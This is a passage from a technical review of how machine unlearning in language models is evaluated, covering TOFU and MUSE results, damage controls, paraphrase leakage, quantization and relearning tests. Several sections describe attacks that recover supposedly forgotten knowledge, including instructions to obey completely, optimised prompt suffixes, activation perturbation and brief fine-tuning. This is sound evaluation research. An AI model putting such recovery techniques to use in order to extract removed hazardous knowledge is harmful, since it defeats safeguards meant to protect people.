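A full sweep takes a lot of computation, and the best settings often don't transfer to another model or dataset. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) offers a substitute that uses the same weight mixing but needs less computation. Its simpler procedure trains two unlearned models that differ only in their random seed. It then searches mixtures of the original model and the better of the two, keeps the best mixture, and searches again between that mixture and the other unlearned model. In total it tests six to eight mixtures.

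The team compared merging with choosing the best of seven tuning runs on TOFU. For gradient ascent with a retain loss on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, merging cut computing time from 4.8 GPU-hours to 1.5. Across benchmarks, tuning took 2.4 to 3.3 times as much computing time as merging. Most of that saving comes from training two models instead of six or seven, so it would shrink if a developer needed only three tuning runs.

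The merged models were usually better as well. On MUSE News, merging raised the utility of ascent with a retain loss from 28.3 to 34.3 and barely changed memorisation. For NPO, merging raised utility from 34.8 to 37.6 and lowered combined memorisation from 29.4 to 24.8. The paper counts both changes as gains, but MUSE's published reference score for that memorisation measure is about 27.6, so the NPO model went from about 1.8 points above the reference to about 2.8 points below it.

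Merging still requires separate selection data. The search picks mixtures by extraction strength on the forget and retain sets, and extraction strength is also part of the overall score that the paper reports for TOFU. The result also depends on search depth. In one test, a combined error score fell from 46 to 25 as the search went from two levels to four.

A second procedure averages models from a developer's existing tuning runs, giving better models more weight and leaving out any that make the mixture worse. It added less than 2% to the computing time on TOFU. Averaging all seven models equally was far less effective, with an error score of 80 against 43 in a test on Qwen2.5-7B.

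Each mixture provides another operating point and requires only an evaluation, so merging could also fill in a forget-retain curve between trained models. That curve would measure unlearning combined with merging, and the unlearning method alone might not reach the same points. The team also found that merging sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened a model's resistance to relearning the forgotten material, which neither axis of the curve measures.

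## How can removal be told from damage?

A model can fail on the forget set because it has lost the knowledge, still holds the knowledge but no longer expresses it, or is too damaged to answer most questions. Neither axis of a forget-retain curve separates these cases. To help distinguish them, an experimenter can check that the model still answers coherently, compare it with a model that lost the same amount of ability for unrelated reasons, and try to recover the forgotten answers. Most of these tests mean little unless the experimenter also runs them on the retrained reference model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that none of the method families it reviews achieves true forgetting, meaning equivalence to that reference.

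### Coherent answers and neighbouring skills

Reading the model's answers exposes the worst damage. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 10% of TOFU's authors from a one-billion-parameter Llama. When they asked what the parents of Takashi Nakamura, an invented author, did for a living, the model repeated the word "always" over and over. This answer scored 0.00, the best possible result, on all three of their forgetting measures. They therefore had another language model separately grade how natural an answer sounds and how far its meaning departs from the original answer. Gibberish can score well on the change in meaning but not on naturalness.

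If a model answers the forget questions with nonsense, the removal was not clean, because a retrained reference answers them in fluent sentences. The nonsense does not show whether the knowledge survives. Fluent answers can also occur when the model has lost knowledge of related topics. Ji and colleagues used gradient ascent with a KL term to make a model forget Isaac Newton. After five epochs, the model declined to say where Newton was born, as intended, and still gave Aristotle's birthplace, which the retain documents covered. But it also answered that it did not know where the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was born, which they did not cover. By the tenth epoch, all three answers had become repetitions of "Christmas", the day Newton was born.

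One chosen example can't show how common this is, but the fifth epoch would have passed an evaluation limited to the forget and retain sets. The test questions should therefore also cover related topics that appear in neither set.

*SoK* describes a harsher test by Thaker and colleagues, who put a forget question and an ordinary question in the same prompt. The unlearned model failed the ordinary question too. A later study examined activations inside models unlearned on TOFU. Questions about retained authors and about authors the model had never seen produced similar activations, while questions about forgotten authors produced very different ones. A model retrained without the forget set should treat forgotten authors like any other unseen authors. The unlearned model still distinguishes them, which fits suppression better than removal.

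### A control for general damage

Partial damage is harder to detect than collapse, because you can't tell from the forget and retain scores how much of the forgetting came from a general decline in the model's abilities.

A damage control can estimate that share. The experimenter takes the original model and harms it in a way that has nothing to do with the forget set, until its retained ability falls to the unlearned model's level. Adding random noise to all the weights would work, and so would gradient ascent on other text. The experimenter then gives the damaged model the forget questions. General damage can explain whatever it lost on them, and only the remaining difference counts as targeted forgetting:

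$$\text{targeted forgetting} = F_{\text{control}} - F_{\text{unlearned}}$$

Here $F$ is the percentage of forget questions answered correctly, with both models at the same retained ability. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Retained ability | Forget score | Targeted forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 90 | – |
| Method A | 60 | 20 | – |
| Noise, matched to A | 60 | 65 | 45 |
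| Ascent on other authors, matched to A | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Method B | 35 | 12 | – |
| Noise, matched to B | 35 | 22 | 10 |
| Ascent on other authors, matched to B | 35 | 16 | 4 |

Method B has the lower forget score, but running ascent on unrelated authors instead produces 74 of its 78 points of forgetting. Method A forgets slightly less in total, but its forgetting is far more selective.

The two controls produce different estimates because they damage the model differently. Noise affects every skill, while ascent on other authors particularly harms the ability to answer questions about authors, much as the unlearning method does. Ascent is therefore the stricter control, but it may be too strict: forgetting one author can make the model forget another with a similar biography, and the subtraction then removes some real targeted forgetting. Reporting both results gives a range, here 30 to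 45 points for method A.

The match should hold on each test of retained ability, not only on the average, since two models can reach the same TOFU utility with different weaknesses. Noise should be drawn several times, and the authors used for the control's ascent should not count towards retained ability. The control also fails when the damage is severe. If the matched model scores 2% on the forget questions, almost nothing is left for a targeted effect to remove, so a difference near zero is uninformative.

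A large difference shows that the method reduced performance on the forget set more than on everything else, but the model may still have the knowledge. A model trained to refuse every question about Varga would also score very well.

None of the studies discussed in this section appears to have run a matched control of this kind. The closest is an experiment that *SoK* describes on methods that change only the weights thought to store the unwanted knowledge. Changing randomly chosen regions of the network worked equally well, which undermined the claim that the location mattered. Comparing methods at equal retained ability also helps, but it ranks them against each other and doesn't include a model damaged without targeting any particular knowledge.

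### The same answer in other words

If a loss looks targeted, the next step is to find out whether the knowledge remains. The easiest way is to rephrase the questions and check whether the model's answers express the same fact in different words. Li and colleagues used NPO to unlearn the same TOFU authors, then asked in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes. The original model had answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", and the unlearned model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The new answer still contains the fact, even though word overlap with the true answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06.

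"English" is also an easy guess, so this example alone proves little. Li and colleagues compared many answers with those of a retrained model. They collected a range of answers from the original model, sorted them by likelihood, and had a language model grade how close each was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The likeliest 20% were closest. After NPO, the model's answers were slightly less close than that group, but closer than the middle group and much closer than the retrained model's answers. The retrained model could guess too, so guessing can't explain that last difference.

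The cause is the squeezing effect described earlier. Suppressing an answer makes the most likely alternatives more probable, and these often mean the same thing as the suppressed answer. In Li and colleagues' runs, both ascent and NPO at first made these alternatives more likely. They stayed likely under NPO, but under ascent their probability later collapsed along with the rest of the model.

*ReLearn* (2025) describes a later stage for single tokens, in which further training also suppresses the runner-up and random tokens replace it. In a model that gives nearly all its probability to one token, the probability spreads over random tokens without a runner-up first becoming the most likely. The risk of leakage through rewording therefore depends on the model and the unlearning strength. An ascent checkpoint saved early may leak the answer in other words, while one saved late may produce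 gibberish.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues sample the model's most confident answers to each forget question and add them to the forget set. On the one-billion-parameter Llama, this raised a combined score for forgetting and utility from 0.58 with NPO to 0.61, while the retrained model scored 0.64. Their token-level version needs less computation and also lowers the probability of the model's current top predictions. Its formula implies that the update is only a smaller ascent step when those few tokens already hold nearly all the probability, so this version should help mainly when the probability is spread more widely.

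Rewording the questions can matter just as much. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which simple paraphrases raised an unlearned model's scores as much as tenfold. *SoK* reports that models unlearned by ascent sometimes answered correctly when prompted with only part of the original question. If a new wording brings back an answer that the reference model doesn't give, the knowledge was still in the model. A failure to recover the answer is evidence only about the wordings tested.

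The reference model must be tested with the same wording because a prompt can give the answer away. In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026), models sort requests into named options. A model retrained without the deleted examples still sorted 21% to 32% of them correctly on BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' questions. On three sets of deleted options from CLINC150, a broader collection of requests, it got 51% to 78% right. When meaningless codes replaced the options' names and descriptions, accuracy fell to zero on BANKING77, and the model got only one deleted example right on CLINC150. Most of its correct answers had come from the names and descriptions. A hint in a reworded question can similarly help any model, whether or not it learned the fact in training.

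### Repeated sampling and lower precision

Most evaluations check one answer per question, usually the most likely one. A model that gives the forgotten answer 2% of the time would normally pass such a test, but it would have a $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, chance of giving that answer at least once in 100 random samples. A reference model that guesses correctly 1% of the time would have a 63% chance. Evaluations should therefore compare the two models' rates rather than check whether the answer ever appears. This takes many samples when the answer is rare, with well over a thousand needed from each model to distinguish 2% from 1%. Cho and colleagues' FADE already compares sampled answers, but uses only 100 per question from each model.

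Another test is to store the weights less precisely. Developers often round weights to four bits, which allows sixteen values, to save memory. If a group of weights runs from −0.04 to 0.04, neighbouring rounded values are about 0.005 apart. When ascent reached its best point on TOFU's smallest task, no weight can have moved by much more than 0.00006. A change of that size moves only about one weight in ninety to a different rounded value. The rounded unlearned model can then be almost identical to the rounded original and still contain the forgotten answers.

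Rounding the weights adds no information about the forget set, so answers that return afterward must have been recoverable from the unlearned model's weights. If the answers do not return, unlearning changed the weights enough for its effect to survive rounding, but that is also true of a badly damaged model.

Dorna and colleagues tested whether rounding brings back forgotten knowledge in unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama. They divided the forget score before rounding by the score after it and capped the ratio at 1, so a low value means that apparent knowledge came back. (The paper's text swaps the two scores, which would raise the ratio when knowledge returned.) The ratio was 0.93 for word overlap but only 0.60 for the probability of the true answer. Rounding therefore often made the forgotten answers more likely without making the model write them out.

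### Relearning, and what to compare it with

In a relearning test, the experimenter trains the unlearned model briefly on a few forget examples and then tests it on the others. A sharp rise in its score suggests that the training reactivated stored knowledge, but only if the rise is larger than that of a reference model that never learned about the forgotten authors and received the same training. The reference model will also improve, because it picks up the style of the answers and can use one fact about an author to guess others. For example, a Hungarian birthplace makes a Hungarian literary prize more likely.

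Dorna and colleagues build this comparison into a score:

$$R = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{rise of the retrained reference}}{\text{rise of the unlearned model}}\right)$$

A score of 1 means the unlearned model recovered no faster than the reference. The example below calculates the score from invented percentages of correct answers on the remaining forget questions.

| Model | Before relearning | After relearning | Rise | R |
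|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 15 | 25 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Unlearned model | 10 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Ruined model | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

The ruined model gets a perfect score because it can hardly learn anything, so its failure to relearn is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. Dorna and colleagues therefore exclude models that lost more than 20% of their utility. This removes the obviously damaged models but doesn't control for damage in the rest, so a model that lost 19% still counts.

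A better check would be to also train the unlearned model on new invented authors. If it learns those at a normal rate but regains the forgotten ones no faster than the reference, general damage is unlikely to explain the slow relearning. If it learns both slowly, the relearning test can't distinguish removal from damage.

Training on text that does not contain the forgotten facts gives stronger evidence, because such text can't teach them directly. *SoK* describes studies in which forgotten material came back after training on related but harmless text, or on other facts independent of those being tested. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten passages restored nearly everything within about 24 steps, while text that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tested whether training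 on lists of first names could restore a forgotten pair, "Anthony" followed by "Mark", and its results suggest that recovery depends on how strongly the training text is correlated with the target. If the forgotten material does not return, the experimenter may therefore only have chosen the wrong text.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn the speed of relearning into a metric. They train the unlearned model on the forget set for $K$ steps and add up how far its error still is from the best achievable:

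$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi(\theta_t, D_F) - \Phi(\theta^*, D_F)\right]$$

$\Phi$ is the error, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ relearning steps, and $\theta^*$ the weights of a model fully trained on the forget set. Summing over all of training uses more information than a single final score. But Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better, which rewards damage. Suppose the error is the prediction loss and the best achievable loss is zero. A sound model whose loss goes 3, 2, 1, 0 has a delay of 6, while a damaged one whose loss goes 100, 50, 10, 0 has a delay of 160, even though both finish relearning at the same step. Measuring the error by accuracy would limit this effect, but a model that had become slow to learn anything would still score well.

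Their upper bound on the delay also grows with the loss on the forget set, and their unlearning method uses gradient ascent partly to raise that loss. The method mixes random noise into the weights at every step too, so a natural control would be a model given only the noise, with the same retained ability. The metric would better fit the aim of matching a retrained model if it rewarded a delay close to the reference's rather than the longest possible delay.

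### Fourteen methods that stop short

The broadest relearning results come from Yin and colleagues, whose study of July 2026 covers fourteen unlearning methods and three sizes of Llama. They trained each unlearned model on twenty TOFU forget examples and found that every method was vulnerable. To explain why, they measured how far the correct token leads or trails its strongest rival:

$$m = \log p(\text{correct token}) - \log p(\text{likeliest wrong token})$$

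They measured this margin at the point in each answer where the model is least certain, then averaged it over the forget set. For the one-billion-parameter reference model, which had never seen the answers, the average was −4.01, so the correct token was typically about 2% as likely as its rival. After NPO, the average was −2.03, which corresponds to about 13%. The unlearned model no longer ranked the correct token first, but it still gave that token a much higher probability relative to its rival than the reference model did.

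In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the margin stayed above the reference's, a pattern Yin and colleagues call the "margin cliff". The one exception was ascent with a retain loss on the eight-billion-parameter model, where the margin ended about 0.5 below the reference's. That model's general utility had collapsed, so the margin fell that low because the model was damaged.

Yin and colleagues prove that the margin stays above the reference's whenever the retain term keeps the odds of the correct token high enough. If the correct token has probability $p$, the most likely wrong token has probability at most $1 - p$, so the margin is never below $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In 34 of the 42 cases, the measured odds alone guarantee the result. The proof doesn't show that the retain term necessarily keeps the odds that high. Yin and colleagues give a plausible mechanism for losses that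 fade as a token becomes unlikely, such as NPO's, but assume it for several other methods. The margin is also an imperfect comparison, because the models may be least certain at different words.

Their remedy is a short additional round of training that keeps making the correct token less likely after the original loss has faded, together with a KL term on general instructions. It lowered the average word overlap after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18, and overlap fell for all fourteen methods. But TOFU's model utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when both figures came from the same evaluation program. The larger drop, from 0.44 to 0.11, compares results from two different programs.

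Some of that resistance is probably damage. With the remedy, the RMU model scored only 0.029 after relearning, one of the lowest results in the comparison, and its utility was 0.000. But a model with zero utility can sometimes recover, as another method, PDU, had a utility of 0.000 before the remedy and still reached 0.428 after relearning. Recovery in a damaged model therefore deserves attention, while a lack of recovery could come from removal or damage. On MMLU, eleven of the fourteen methods stayed within 0.03 of their earlier scores at the two larger model sizes, so much of the loss there may be confined to questions like TOFU's. At the smallest size, three methods fell towards chance.

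The remedy also over-unlearns, pushing the margin far below the reference model's. Its penalty weakens once the margin falls below the reference's, but it has no term to pull the margin back up. On the smallest model, the average margin ended 30.8 below the reference's, which means the correct token was typically more than ten trillion times less likely, relative to its strongest rival, than in the reference model. Only two of the fourteen treated models passed TOFU's forget-quality test, though none had passed before treatment.

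Relearning scores also need a baseline from a model retrained without the forget data. Yin and colleagues plot them against the original model's score, which marks full recovery. In Ji and colleagues' results, a retrained Llama-2-7B scored about 0.40 on the same forget task without any relearning. The models and evaluation programs differ, but much of the 0.41 average after relearning could come from what any fluent model would infer from the wording of the questions. A score of 0.18 would then be well below that of a model that had never seen the forget data. Giving the retrained model the same twenty-example training would show how much of the 0.41 is recovered knowledge.

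The margin predicted relearning well, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 at the three sizes. General damage could contribute to these correlations, since it can both lower the margin and slow relearning. A control model damaged to each utility level without targeted unlearning would separate removal from damage.

### One audit, opposite results

Prompting can also give misleading results when a model is damaged. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, audited six unlearning methods on three benchmarks, using five prompt-based attacks and one of their own. This attack adds noise to the words that name the forgotten subject, records how the model's internal activations change, and feeds that difference back into the model while it answers the original question.

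The table shows their ROUGE-L recall scores for Llama-3-8B after it was trained to forget thirty famous people. The original model scored 0.794.

| Audit | After gradient ascent | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.274 | 0.456 |
| Instruction to obey completely | 0.157 | 0.805 |
| Related questions and answers in the prompt | 0.024 | 0.804 |
| Automatically optimised suffix | 0.405 | 0.399 |
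| Activation change | 0.538 | 0.525 |

A simple instruction restored the refusal-trained model's full score, so that model had only learned not to answer. The ascent model did worse with the same instruction and failed almost completely with helpful examples, which normally improve an undamaged model's answers. But changing its activations nearly doubled its score, although this attack supplies no part of the answer. Ascent had most likely damaged the model and left some of the knowledge in place. An auditor who used only the prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

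Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that knowledge remains after unlearning, but their main results include no retrained model, so it is unclear how much of a score of 0.538 comes from fluent guessing. Another problem is that the score rose after unlearning on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. The original model scored 0.629, and every unlearned version scored between 0.695 and 0.774 before any attack. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model more about these people. The unlearned versions may have scored higher because they gave longer answers, since the score does not penalise extra words.

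Very strong attacks create the opposite risk, that removed knowledge seems to be still present. *SoK* reports that an attacker who optimises a prompt's numerical vectors directly, instead of choosing words, can make a model produce text that it never learned. The answer then comes from the attack. Running the same attack on a reference model that never learned the text would expose this, because that model would produce the answer too. The same caution applies to hazardous knowledge, but there is normally no reference model to test.

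### Which scores can be trusted?

All these tests depend on a forget score that reflects whether a model has the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues checked twelve such scores on TOFU with the one-billion-parameter Llama. They trained thirty models on the forget information in various formats, such as biographies and paraphrases, and thirty on similar material without it. A score's faithfulness is the probability that it ranks a random model with the knowledge above a random model without it, so 0.5 is chance. They then tested roughly 400 unlearned models, after filtering, by rounding their weights and by relearning, to see whether the forgetting measured by each score would last. Each score's overall rating combines its faithfulness with its results on both tests.

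| Score | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% membership test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength did best overall. The truth ratio separated the two groups of models most reliably, but many models that scored as unlearned on it recovered much faster than the reference. A good score right after unlearning therefore doesn't guarantee that the forgetting will last.

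The ranking may not carry over to other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the ranking with thirteen scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images as well as text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first and ROUGE-L second, whereas ROUGE had ranked eighth of twelve on the text model.

Both studies leave out the models in which removal is hardest to distinguish from damage. The sixty models in the faithfulness test had either learned the forget information or never seen it, and none had been damaged by unlearning. The tests of rounding and relearning excluded any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. The rankings therefore don't measure how well the scores work on ruined models. Extraction strength, the best of the twelve, falls to zero when a model can no longer complete any sentence, just as it would after perfect forgetting. Adding models trained on the forget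 information and damaged by noise would test whether any of these scores can separate damage from removal.
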